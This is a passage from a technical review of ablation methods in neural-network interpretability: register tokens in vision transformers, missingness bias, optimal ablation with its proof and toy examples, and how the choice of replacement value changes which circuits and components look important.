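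The class token was meant to show the opposite pattern. Replacing it with its mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, the same as with zeros and chance level for 1,000 categories. Parodi and colleagues infer that the class token carries information specific to each image, and that only the registers tolerate replacement. But the set-up almost guarantees this result, because the researchers replaced the class token after the last block, where the classifier reads it. The classifier received the same vector for every image and had to give the same answer each time, which is correct for one image in 1,000. A more demanding positive control would replace tokens that the classifier does not read directly, for example by shuffling patch tokens in the middle of the network.

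The researchers also conclude that registers keep the patch features from depending on the class token. Zeroing the class token cut DINOv2's segmentation score from 70.8% to 33.7% without registers, but lowered it by less than 1 point in models with registers. However, they report no segmentation score with a mean or shuffled class token, so, as with the register drops, part of the 37-point drop may come from the zeros themselves.

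### How much content was there to remove?

Preserved performance is more informative when the replacement changed the network's internal state. To check this, Parodi and colleagues compared each patch's final features with and without the replacement, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the small DINOv2, the mean, noise and shuffled registers gave similarities of 0.952 to 0.959, an angle of about 17 degrees. The researchers argue that the replacements did alter the network's internal state while preserving performance.

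That argument is stronger for DINOv2 than for DINOv3. In DINOv3, the same three replacements gave similarities of 0.998 to 0.999 (about 3 degrees), while zeros gave 0.584 (54 degrees). The patches evidently received almost the same signal from another image's registers as from their own, either because the registers differ little between images or because the patches hardly use the differences. If the registers differ little, all three replacements were close to the original values, so their agreement is no more convincing than a single test. In that case, the result shows that the registers held little content to remove, not that the network can cope with losing a lot of content. Measuring how much the registers vary between images would help to separate these possibilities.

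Cosine similarity can also be high when the informative parts of two features differ. Patch features in DINOv3 are concentrated in few directions, and if they share a large common part, it will outweigh the smaller, informative part in the similarity. This is less of a concern for the tasks tested, because their scores did not change.

The registers do hold some content, since Parodi and colleagues could predict an image's category from individual registers. But classification, segmentation and correspondence did not require this information. Parodi and colleagues limit their conclusion to such tasks on frozen features, where the network's weights stay fixed and a simple method reads its output. They leave open whether register content matters when someone adapts the network to a new task or uses it to generate images.

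Later work found that registers do matter for reconstructing images. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained decoders to reconstruct pictures from the frozen output of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Some decoders received only the patches, and others also received the four registers. Adding the registers reduced a standard measure of the difference between original and reconstructed images by 9.5% for DINOv2 and 5.2% for DINOv3. The registers helped most with colour and brightness.

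The researchers then took a decoder trained with DINOv2's registers and changed only the registers. Over 50,000 images, the error in structure and texture was 0.104 with the real registers, 0.112 with registers that a small network predicted from the same image's patches, 0.129 with the mean, and 0.133 with predictions for a different image. The predictions for a different image did more damage than the mean, probably because they give the decoder wrong information about colour and light.

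Much of the 0.025 increase in error under the mean arose because this decoder had learned to rely on registers, so the increase does not measure how much information only the registers held. On three other sets of images, a decoder that had never received registers had an error only 0.005 to 0.007 higher than one that had. The comparison is rough because the images differ, but it suggests that a decoder can learn to recover most of the missing information from the patches.

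Drexlin and colleagues tested more directly whether registers carry content. They altered the colour and saturation of a picture, computed its registers, and gave these to the decoder with the patches of the unaltered picture. The average colour of the reconstruction moved about halfway towards the altered picture's, which shows that the registers carry information about colour and that the decoder uses it. The researchers describe registers as "dispensable for classification, but not in general". This agrees with Parodi and colleagues, since the two studies tested different uses of the same tokens.

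### Blacked-out pixels and missing patches

The usual replacement for part of an image is black pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that black squares can act as evidence for the wrong answer. They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole picture and therefore needs a value for every pixel. When they blacked out random squares covering half of each image, the network's predictions shifted towards a few categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

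Removing the squares in a different order made little difference to this pattern. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant parts were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to what was still visible. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random pixels gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a viewer could often still recognise the object in a completely blurred picture. A less disruptive replacement can therefore leave some of the content in place.

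With a vision transformer, the experimenter can instead delete the tokens of the unwanted patches before the first attention layer and keep the original position encodings of the others. When Jain and colleagues did this with a transformer similar in size to ResNet-50, most of its predictions stayed the same even after they removed large parts of the image, and its predictions did not drift towards unrelated categories.

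They also checked whether missing patches were unfamiliar to the transformer. They trained new copies of both models with half of each image missing, using black squares for ResNet-50 and deleted tokens for the transformer. If a model makes errors because the removal is unfamiliar, this training should reduce them. It made ResNet-50 much more stable but barely changed the transformer's behaviour, so the original transformer seems to have handled shorter sequences well without being trained on them.

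The main comparison changes two things at once, the network and the method of removal. In an additional test, the researchers gave the transformer black squares too. It still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. Deleting the tokens reduced the bias further.

Missingness bias matters because many methods explain a prediction by removing parts of the input. One such method, LIME, switches regions of an image on and off at random and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. Different colours produced lists of important regions that agreed hardly more than random lists would. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest also changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as removing random ones, because any removal did so much damage that it hid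 the differences between important and unimportant regions. When LIME was run on the transformer and regions were removed by deleting their tokens, its ranking clearly outperformed a random one.

Other researchers have since adopted token removal for this reason. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) removes one token at a time from a medical image until the prediction changes from "polyp" to "no polyp". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the method to find models that rely on irrelevant parts of an image. The method cannot be applied to convolutional networks.

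### When removing a token is itself disruptive

Deleting a token changes the length of the sequence, so the experimenter has to select the position encodings that belong to the remaining tokens, as *TinyDrop* (2025) points out. Deletion is more complicated in models that combine images and text. Qwen2-VL, for example, merges each square of four neighbouring patches into one token. According to *SpurLens* (2025), an experimenter can therefore only remove areas of 28 by 28 pixels, and also has to reduce the number of places that the text input reserves for the image. A mistake in either step would introduce a new distribution shift.

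Even a correct deletion shifts attention weight to the remaining tokens. If the removed token had 10% of the weight, the weight of every other token rises by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11%. If it had most of the weight, the other weights more than double. According to *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025), this rescaling makes the effect of masking tokens in a trained model hard to predict. Masking the tokens with massive activations in the last layer slightly improved the ImageNet accuracy of DINOv2 and CLIP, a model that links images to text. But in language models, removing the first few tokens can make performance collapse, as described earlier.

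Jain and colleagues removed ordinary patches, which are numerous and usually receive little attention each. Their results don't show what happens when registers are removed, because registers hold constants and receive much of the attention. Parodi and colleagues did not test removing registers either. The depth at which a token is removed also matters, because a token deleted halfway through a network has already passed information to other tokens, so its content may survive in them.

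The gaps can also carry information. If an experimenter deletes exactly the patches that show a giraffe, the positions of the remaining tokens still outline a giraffe. Removing patches at random avoids this problem.

### Later work on missingness bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found missingness bias in medical models, including a vision transformer that looks for tumours in brain scans. The model classified one intact scan correctly but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. Many other scans showed the same shift. A transformer can therefore still show the bias when it receives black pixels.

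They measured the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each category before and after the removal. If $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to category $c$, and $q_c$ the share of inputs with missing parts, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The bias is 0 when the shares are equal. If the model predicts "tumour" for 50% of the intact scans but only 10% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. The measure compares only the overall shares, so a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would also score 0. A low value therefore doesn't show that individual predictions are sound.

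Replacing the missing parts with average values or, for text, leaving out words gave inconsistent results across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. XGBoost, a widely used method for tables, can process empty cells directly, but this was also unreliable and increased the bias on two datasets. How well a model handles a missing-value marker depends on how it was trained on inputs containing that marker.

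Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's output instead of its input. They multiply the output scores by a matrix and add a constant vector, both chosen so that predictions for incomplete inputs agree with those for the intact ones. This correction reduced the bias, often by more than retraining the model, and improved accuracy on incomplete inputs. Much of the error in these models was therefore a regular shift in the output that preserved useful information.

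### What a preserved score proves, and what a drop does not

In the results above, unchanged performance supports a stronger conclusion than a drop does. If performance stays the same under even one replacement that carries no information about the input, the network didn't need the removed content for that task. A drop under one replacement does not show that the lost content was responsible, since another replacement might have preserved performance. Before Parodi and colleagues tried the mean, the 36.6-point drop in DINOv3 seemed to be strong evidence that the network needed the registers' content. Li and Janson's optimal ablation, discussed below, turns this reasoning into a formal bound.

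Zero ablation is a useful first test because a preserved score shows that the task doesn't require the removed content, even if the replacement is unrealistic. For example, zeroing the class token in DINOv3 left segmentation at 78.5%, which shows that this task requires neither the token's content nor its constant part. If the score falls, the experimenter has to try other replacements.

A preserved score supports this conclusion only if the replacement removed the content. Blurring pixels doesn't do this, because the object is still visible. Nor would using a separate average for each category, because the average would reveal the category. The network must also be unable to restore the content at the same place, so Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers after every block.

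The conclusion also applies only to the score that the experimenter measured. An accuracy of 62% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point, so the test could miss a small contribution from the content. The average can also stay the same while results improve on some images and worsen on others. A model may still use content it doesn't need, such as the output of an attention head that a backup head can replace. The decoder that Drexlin and colleagues trained used the registers even though their information about colour was largely available from the patches.

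After a drop in the score, trying more replacements can only gradually strengthen the case that lost content caused it. Even if the mean, matched noise and shuffled values all lower the score, an untested replacement might preserve it. Evidence of a different kind can help. In the colour experiment by Drexlin and colleagues, new content in the registers changed the output in a predictable direction. A replacement that was merely strange would be unlikely to shift a picture's colours towards those of one particular altered version.

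## How much of the damage comes from lost information?

If zeros, averages and values from other inputs all lower a model's score, lost information may explain all, some or none of the drop. Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, puts an upper limit on how much it can explain. The method replaces a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage to the model's output. Because the constant is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular input, so the damage that remains is the most that lost information can account for.

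### Measuring the damage

The measure of damage is the ablation loss gap. Let $M(X)$ be the intact model's prediction for a random input $X$, and $M(X;A)$ its prediction when an experimenter replaces the component's activation with $A$. The gap is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(M(X;A),\,M(X)\big)\big],$$

where $L$ is a loss function and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs and, if the replacement is random, over replacements too. For language models, Li and Janson mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss. It is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

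The loss compares the ablated model with the intact model, not with the correct answers. If a component only adds noise that changes the predictions but makes them no better or worse on average, ablating it would still produce a positive gap. Li and Janson accept this because they want to explain what the model does, including its mistakes. Comparing with the intact model also requires fewer examples for a reliable estimate, because the intact model gives a probability for every possible next word, while a text shows only one next word at each point.

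Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zeros, the dataset mean, matched noise and a value from another randomly chosen input all meet this condition. In a partial ablation, the replacement may still depend on the input. For example, adding random noise to the actual activation leaves some of the original signal.

### Deletion and spoofing

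A replacement can raise the loss by removing information that later layers would have used (the deletion effect) or by passing false information to those layers (the spoofing effect).

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a model that has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. The intact model gives each input its own label with complete certainty. Without the component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite, but the lost information accounts for only 0.69 of it.

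In this example, the replacement makes the model treat one input as another. A replacement can also conflict with the information from the other components, so later layers process a combination that never occurred in training.

Spoofing and distribution shift overlap but are not the same. An ordinary value taken from another input can still mislead the model, and a value that never occurred in training does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would have responded to the original. An estimate of the spoofing effect therefore includes the effects of both false information and out-of-distribution inputs, and does not show how much each contributed.

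### Why the best constant sets a limit

The optimal constant is

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\, g(a),\qquad g(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(M(X;a),\,M(X)\big)\big].$$

Here $g(a)$ is the average loss when the component outputs $a$ for every input, and $a^*$ is the value that minimizes $g(a)$. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller gap than setting the output to $a^*$. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any total ablation, with a replacement $A$ that may be random. Look only at the runs in which $A$ happens to equal a particular value $a$.
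2. Because $A$ is independent of the input, the inputs in these runs have the same distribution as all inputs. The average loss in these runs is therefore $g(a)$.
3. The gap of the whole procedure is the average of $g(A)$ over all the values that $A$ can take.
4. By definition, $g(a)$ is never smaller than $g(a^*)$. An average of such values cannot be smaller than $g(a^*)$ either, so $\Delta_{\text{opt}}\le\Delta$.

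The second step fails for partial ablation, where the replacement and the input are related. In the extreme case, the replacement is the original activation, so the gap is 0 no matter how important the component is.

Zeros and the optimal constant both remove everything the component conveyed about the input. Any extra damage from zeros, $\Delta_{\text{zero}}-\Delta_{\text{opt}}$, is therefore due entirely to spoofing, not lost information. The same holds for any extra damage from using the mean or a value from another input.

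The argument works for any loss that is an average over inputs, including the error rate, so it also applies to results described earlier. For the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, replacing them with the best constants would do at least as well as replacing them with their means, so lost information explains at most 0.01 of the 32.20 points of accuracy lost under zeros. By the same reasoning, the whole drop in the small DINOv3's classification accuracy under zeroed registers was spoofing, apart from sampling error. Finding the best constants was unnecessary in both cases because the means already limited the effect of lost information to nearly zero.

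### Toy examples

The size of a gap can depend more on the replacement than on the content it replaces. In a simple example, a model's output depends on a single component, and the loss is the squared difference from the intact output.

Suppose first that the component is 9 or 11, equally often, and the model outputs it unchanged. Replacing it with zero gives an error of 9 or 11, so the gap is $(81+121)/2=101$. Using its value from another input gives no error half of the time and an error of 2 otherwise, so the gap is $(0+4)/2=2$. Using the mean, 10, always gives an error of 1, so the gap is 1. A constant $c$ has a gap of $1+(10-c)^2$, so no constant has a smaller gap than the mean. At least 100 of the 101 gap from using zero is therefore due to spoofing.

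The same calculation works for any component that the model outputs unchanged. If the component has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gap is $\sigma^2+\mu^2$ when it is replaced with zeros, $2\sigma^2$ when it is replaced with another input's value or matched noise, and $\sigma^2$ when it is replaced with its mean. Only $\sigma^2$ reflects content, since $\mu^2$ is just the squared distance of the mean from zero, and for many components $\mu^2$ could be the larger of the two.

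The mean can be a worse choice than another constant, because it may be a value that the model never received in training. Suppose that the component is −1 or +1, equally often, and the model outputs its absolute value, which is always 1. The output doesn't depend on the sign, so the component has no useful information to lose. The mean is 0, so replacing the component with zero or with the mean gives an output of 0 and a gap of 1. A value from another input gives the correct output every time, as does a constant of −1 or +1, so the optimal gap is 0.

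A variation on this example shows why the optimal gap is only an upper bound on the deletion effect. The component is still −1 or +1, but the model now outputs −1 for any negative value and +1 for everything else. Whatever constant the experimenter chooses, the output is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 2, so the gap is 2. If the model could output intermediate values to reflect uncertainty, it would output 0 and the gap would be 1, so the deletion effect is 1. The other 1 is spoofing, which no constant can avoid because this model outputs either −1 or +1 for every value.

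| Replacement | 9 or 11, output unchanged | −1 or +1, output is the absolute value | −1 or +1, output is the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Another input's value | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Matched noise (bell-shaped) | 2 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Deletion effect alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All the replacements in the last column agree, even though half of the gap is spoofing, so agreement between replacements does not show that a gap consists of lost content. Li and Janson acknowledge this limit of their method, noting that if a component normally conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that works as a compromise between the possible inputs.

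### Finding the constant

Li and Janson search for the optimal constant by gradient descent, because it can't be derived directly from the equations of a real network. They start from the component's mean activation over the task's inputs. On a small batch of inputs, they calculate how the loss changes with each entry of the constant, move each entry slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat with new batches. The model's weights stay fixed.

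In the absolute-value example, the loss falls as the constant rises from 0.1, so a search that starts there with a step size of 0.1 moves to 0.28, then to 0.42, and eventually approaches 1. A search that starts at exactly 0 could get stuck, because the loss has a sharp peak there and common software treats the slope at the peak as 0. An average over real data is rarely exactly 0, but a search can still settle on a constant that is not the best one. The measured gap is then larger than the optimal gap. It is still a valid upper bound on the deletion effect, but a looser one.

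The measured gap can also be too small if an experimenter fits the constant to a few inputs and tests it on the same ones. Testing on new inputs prevents this. In an experiment on how models recall facts, Li and Janson fitted constants on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the other 40%.

No search is necessary with squared loss if the model's output changes in proportion to the component's value, as in the example with 9 and 11, because the mean is then the best constant. The strength of the response may vary between inputs, as long as it is unrelated to the component's value. Li and Janson note that real networks are usually far from this linear case.

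*Causal Mechanism Reduction*, a 2026 paper on making networks smaller, gives an approximate formula for attention heads that avoids the search. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) calculates each entry of the constant as

$$C^*=\frac{\sum_s \eta_s h_s-\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s \eta_s},$$

where $h_s$ is the head's actual value on input $s$, $g_s$ is the slope of the loss and $\eta_s$ is its curvature, which describes how quickly the loss rises as the value moves away. If the loss compares the model with its own intact predictions, it is already at its minimum for the actual values and the slopes are zero. The formula then gives a weighted average in which sensitive inputs count for more. For example, if the loss has a curvature of 4 on an input with value 9 and a curvature of 1 on an input with value 11, the constant is $(4\cdot 9+1\cdot 11)/5=9.4$. With equal curvature everywhere, it is the ordinary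 mean.

Such a formula describes the loss near the actual activations and may fail for a constant far from them. In the absolute-value example, the curvature is the same at −1 and +1, so the formula gives 0 as the constant, which is the worst choice between −1 and +1.

### The indirect-object task

Li and Janson compared the replacements in GPT-2 small on a well-studied task. The model reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John", the indirect object. Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately and measured the gap for each.

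They also used counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a partner prompt that differs from the original only in the information relevant to the task. Here, the partner is the same sentence with other, randomly chosen names. The ablation is partial because the partner prompt keeps the rest of the original sentence, which makes contradictions with the other components less likely. Li and Janson consider it perhaps the best earlier measure of lost content where a good partner prompt exists.

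| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Another input's value | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over partner prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

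For the median component, the optimal gap is 11.1% of the gap under zeros, so spoofing accounts for at least 88.9% of the damage from zeros. It also accounts for at least 67.0% of the damage from using the mean and at least 82.3% of the damage from using another input's value. The averages differ even more, with a gap about 17 times as large under zeros as under the optimal constant. A few components with very large gaps probably raise the averages for the other replacements.

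The gap under zeros might have been even larger if Li and Janson had also zeroed the first position. It holds the same padding token for every prompt, and they left it unchanged in every test because its activations convey nothing about the input. This position is probably an attention sink, and zeroing it would have deleted any constant stored there.

On this task, replacing an activation with its value from another input does almost as much damage as replacing it with zeros, even though the replacement is a real activation. The prompts have different sentence structures, so the value at a given position may represent a verb in one prompt and a name in another. Li and Janson found that the same replacement did much less damage on a task whose prompts all share one template.

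A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the components identically by importance. The optimal constant agrees with counterfactual ablation most closely (0.907), and zeros agree least (0.590). This supports the optimal constant only to the extent that the counterfactual ranking is itself right, and counterfactual ablation can mislead a model too. For example, a head that normally passes on the name "John" will pass on a wrong name when its activation comes from the partner prompt. Li and Janson point out that counterfactual ablation removes less information than the optimal constant but still causes a higher loss, which lost information cannot explain.

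Counterfactual ablation is also hard to apply to ordinary text, because the partner prompt should match the original word for word except where the relevant information differs. To study the effect of "not", for example, an experimenter might compare "Paris is a city" with "Paris is not a city", but the extra word shifts everything after it by one position. Optimal ablation avoids this problem because it doesn't use partner prompts.

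### Does the fitted constant do too much?

A constant can carry information about the task even though it carries none about the particular input. Every prompt in the indirect-object task calls for a name, so a fitted constant could cause later layers to raise the probability of names in general, without indicating which name is correct. The model might then perform better than it would without the component. In the worst case, fitting constants would amount to retraining the model for the task.

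Li and Janson tested this concern on circuits, small sets of connections between components that an experimenter leaves intact while ablating all the others. If constants alone could perform the task, a random circuit should do almost as well as one selected for it. On the indirect-object task, random circuits had an average loss of 4.529 when the mean replaced everything outside them and 2.723 when fitted constants did. The selected circuit's loss with fitted constants was 0.176. On a second task, in which the model completes a year that must be later than a given one, random circuits had losses of 1.010 with the mean and 0.900 with fitted constants, compared with 0.029 for the selected circuit.

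Fitted constants evidently cannot replace the connections that a task requires. But they lowered the loss of random circuits by 40% on the first task, and the experiment does not show whether they did so by avoiding spoofing or by supplying task-level information. To save time, Li and Janson fitted the constants for this comparison on 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, though a smaller test suggested that more batches would not have improved the random circuits much.

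The same concern applies to the mean, so experimenters who count task-level information as part of the content should fit the constant or compute the mean on a broader set of inputs.

### Should the replacement be a natural value?

Another objection is that the fitted constant may be a value that the component never produces. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate what a model uses for a task, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite researchers who prefer counterfactual replacements because these are always values that the component would produce for some input.

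Li and Janson reply that replacing a neuron's value with a natural one can still put the network in an unnatural state. The value of one neuron can usually be predicted almost exactly from the others in its layer, so changing it alone nearly always creates a combination that the network has never produced. They prefer to judge a replacement by its effect on later computation. In the example with 9 and 11, the constant 10 never occurs naturally, but it does less damage than either natural value.

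This reply is enough for the upper bound, because the proof does not require $a^*$ to be natural. It is less convincing as an account of how the model normally works. Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, especially if the model can reach the same answer in several ways. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But language models do have backup heads, so a small optimal gap does not show that the model normally ignores the component.

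If training with dropout has made zero a neutral value for a network, the gap under zeros is a good measure of deletion. Li and Janson see two drawbacks to such training. Retraining produces a different network from the one the experimenter wanted to understand. Dropout also trains a network to spread the same computation over many components, which shrinks the gap for each one.

### Dependence on the inputs

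The optimal gap depends on both the component and the set of inputs. Suppose the component in the example has the value 9 for pictures of cats and 11 for pictures of dogs. On a mixture of both, the optimal gap is 1. On cats alone, the gap is 0 because the constant 9 reproduces the output perfectly.

The optimal gap on a mixture is at least as large as the weighted average of the optimal gaps on its parts, because one constant has to serve all of them. A gap near zero on a narrow task is therefore weak evidence about broader use. The choice of prompts also matters for counterfactual ablation. According to Mueller and colleagues, the partner prompt largely defines the task. If a random name replaces the original one, the model only has to tell the correct name from a random name.

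The number of constants also matters. For the single-component tests, Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each position in the prompt, so the replacement could reflect typical differences between early and late words. In their circuit experiments, they used one constant for all positions, and the fitted constants still did less damage than the other replacements.

If a mean is calculated for each position and only one prompt in the dataset is long enough to reach the last position, the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation, which identifies the prompt. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions.

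### Use since 2024

Other researchers have used optimal ablation, but the compute it needs limits where they can apply it. Computing a mean takes one pass over the data, while fitting a constant takes many forward and backward passes through the model. Mueller and colleagues found that the running time became impractical as models grew. They reported results for GPT-2 small and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but not for Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1 8B. They also simplified the method by fitting the constants before searching for a circuit, and by using the loss on the task's dataset instead of the distance from the model's own predictions. In their comparison of circuits, optimal ablation did about as well as mean ablation.

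*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and Park and colleagues mention optimal ablation but use zeros, a simpler replacement, in their main experiments, so the damage they report may include an unknown amount of spoofing.

Kousar and Zia instead compare an ablation with other changes of the same size at the same place, and ask how much of the effect any such change would have caused. This shows whether a component's effect is distinguishable from that of an arbitrary disturbance, whereas the optimal gap puts an upper bound on how much of the damage can be explained by lost content.

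A large optimal gap does not show what information was lost. To investigate this, Li and Janson suggest fitting several constants and using whichever works best for each input. If a component only sorts inputs into a few classes, a few constants should reduce the gap to almost zero. For the component whose output is either 9 or 11, two constants remove the gap entirely. The number of constants needed indicates how many of the component's distinctions the later layers use. This method is no longer a total ablation, because the choice of constant depends on the input.

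## Does the choice of replacement change which parts look important?

On the indirect-object task, the ranking of components under zeros differed considerably from the ranking under counterfactual replacements. Spoofing would hardly matter in a search for a model's important parts if it inflated every component's damage by the same factor, because the ranking would stay the same. How much the replacement matters also depends on the experiment. In a removal test, the experimenter replaces one or a few components and leaves the rest of the model intact, to find out whether the model needs them. A keep-only test involves replacing everything except a proposed circuit, to find out whether the circuit is enough.

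### Removal and keep-only tests

Keep-only tests are more sensitive to the replacement because they replace far more of the model. Suppose a model's answer leads the next most likely answer by 2 logits. The circuit adds 5 to this lead, and the thousands of other components together add 40 and subtract 43.

If the experimenter removes the circuit by replacing its output with zeros, the lead becomes −3. If the experimenter uses the mean instead, and the circuit adds 0.5 on an average input, the lead becomes −2.5. The model gives the wrong answer in both cases. If the experimenter keeps only the circuit and replaces the other components' outputs with zeros, the lead is 5, which is larger than in the intact model. With values from another input, the other components might add 38 and subtract 45, for a lead of −2. The circuit then appears to fail, although its own contribution has not changed.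 In a real model the effect can be larger, because the circuit's components compute from the replaced values.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both tests on a 12-layer language model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Oskin counted each MLP unit and each channel of an attention head as a component, for a total of 46,080, and calculated how much each one added to or subtracted from the logit of the predicted word. The circuit was the set of components with the largest positive contributions.

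| Replacement | Prediction changes when the circuit is removed | Prediction survives when only the circuit is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Another input's value | 75% | 3% |

The three replacements agree within seven points in the removal test, because a large contribution to the answer disappears whichever replacement is used. In the keep-only test, the circuit preserves about eleven times as many predictions when everything outside it is set to zero as when it is replaced with values from another input. Oskin explains that zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes the components that opposed the answer. Together, these components typically oppose the predicted word 20 times as strongly as the net support for it in this model, and 7 times as strongly across 18 models. Zeros can therefore make a circuit look more capable than it is, just as they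 can make a single component look more important than it is.

The low score of 3% may reflect false information from the other input as well as an incomplete circuit. In the intact model, support and opposition outside the circuit largely cancel, but values from another input need not cancel for the current word. If the opposition is 20 times the net support, a 5% imbalance is as large as the net support. The comparison also covers only one model.

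Oskin nevertheless used zeros to search for the smallest set of components that reproduces a prediction at one position. The median set had eight components, while sets of eight randomly chosen components never reproduced the prediction in 115 attempts. The count excludes the 12% of predictions that the model made even when every component at that position was set to zero.

Instead of using only zeros, a related search also replaced the removed components with the output of a fixed linear map, which estimates each layer's output from its input. The circuits it found had a median of 18 components with the map and 16 with zeros, so their small size does not depend on using zeros. But the map's output varies with the input and so carries information about it. The map alone reproduced a quarter of the predictions without any circuit, and the comparison excludes those predictions.

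More than one set of components can pass a keep-only test. When the search began from random components, it usually found another sufficient set, and about a fifth of the pairs of sets shared no components.

### When zeros make a circuit larger

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* used replacements to shrink GPT-2 small to the parts that one task requires. The procedure starts at the last layer and ablates one component at a time. If the model's predictions then differ from the original ones by less than a chosen threshold, the procedure removes the component permanently. Removal deletes the component under zero ablation but leaves a constant vector in its place under mean ablation.

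At the same threshold, the procedure generally kept more components with zeros than with means. One task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". With zeros, the researchers could remove only about 20% of the model, not counting the word embeddings, before accuracy fell rapidly to 0%. With means, they obtained a model 33% smaller that still scored 100%. It contained all the MLPs but only two of the 144 attention heads. When they also allowed the procedure to remove MLPs, one model was 66% smaller and scored 83.6%.

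The researchers attribute the poorer results with zeros to distribution shift in later components. The two-head model also has constants in place of the 142 missing heads. These constants may supply something the task requires, such as a general tendency to predict capital letters after an opening bracket, so it would be misleading to conclude that two heads and the MLPs perform the task alone.

The choice of replacement may also explain why the procedure's results differed from earlier analyses of which heads matter. When the procedure removed only heads, the reduced models kept on average 20% of the heads that other researchers had identified by hand for the acronym task, 37.5% for the task of completing a later year, and 57.4% for the indirect-object task. One possible reason, according to the researchers, is that some earlier work used resample ablation, in which the replacement comes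 from another input. A head can look important under that test even if its average can replace it. Other differences, such as the order of ablation and the measure of damage, could also contribute.

Zeros therefore helped the circuit in Oskin's keep-only test but made it harder to find a small circuit here. The prompts probably account for part of the difference. All the acronym prompts have the same form, so an average over them can preserve much of what later layers need for the task. An average over varied text is less likely to do so for any particular sentence.

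### One feature and two answers

An independent experimenter tried to trace a feature of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to a single attention head. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each hidden state as a combination of a few features. This autoencoder had about 16,000 features and used at most 100 of them for each token.

The chosen feature responded to induction, the pattern in which a model reads "A B … A" and predicts "B". The experimenter ran the model on 2,000 artificial sequences of this kind, ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time, and measured how the feature's activation changed.

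| Head in layer 12 | Change with zeros | Change with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zeros as the replacement, head 3 seemed to be the main source of the feature. Replacing head 3 with its mean instead slightly strengthened the feature, and the largest change came from head 2, which had seemed irrelevant under zeros. The experimenter had drafted a description of a simple circuit linking head 3 to the feature before trying the mean.

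The two methods did agree in another case. Ablating head 6 lowered a different feature, which responds to repeated or parallel phrasing, by about 30% with either replacement.

The experiment covered one model, one layer and one autoencoder size, and the effect sizes come from a single run. It did not include resample ablation. The result with mean replacement could also arise because several heads each contribute a little, or because another head can take over from head 3.

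The mean may also have preserved some of the signal it was supposed to remove. The experimenter averaged each head's output over the same artificial sequences, all of which contain a repeated word. If head 3 signals that a word has occurred before, part of that signal may be common to all the sequences and survive in the average. The result therefore removes the evidence for a simple circuit but does not rule out a role for head 3. Averaging over text without repetitions would better test whether the feature depends on this signal.

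### When the choice matters little

Replacing a component's output with zero or with its mean does similar damage when the mean is close to zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that this holds for most attention neurons, the numbers that an attention head computes before its final matrix. In the models they studied, most of these numbers vary roughly symmetrically around zero. A minority do not, including some that cluster around two nonzero values.

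The researchers replaced the values of a random half of the attention neurons in several models. One replacement was each neuron's most common value, a method they call peak ablation. The table gives the percent accuracy of Mistral 7B at predicting the next word, RoBERTa at filling in hidden words, and ViT at classifying images.

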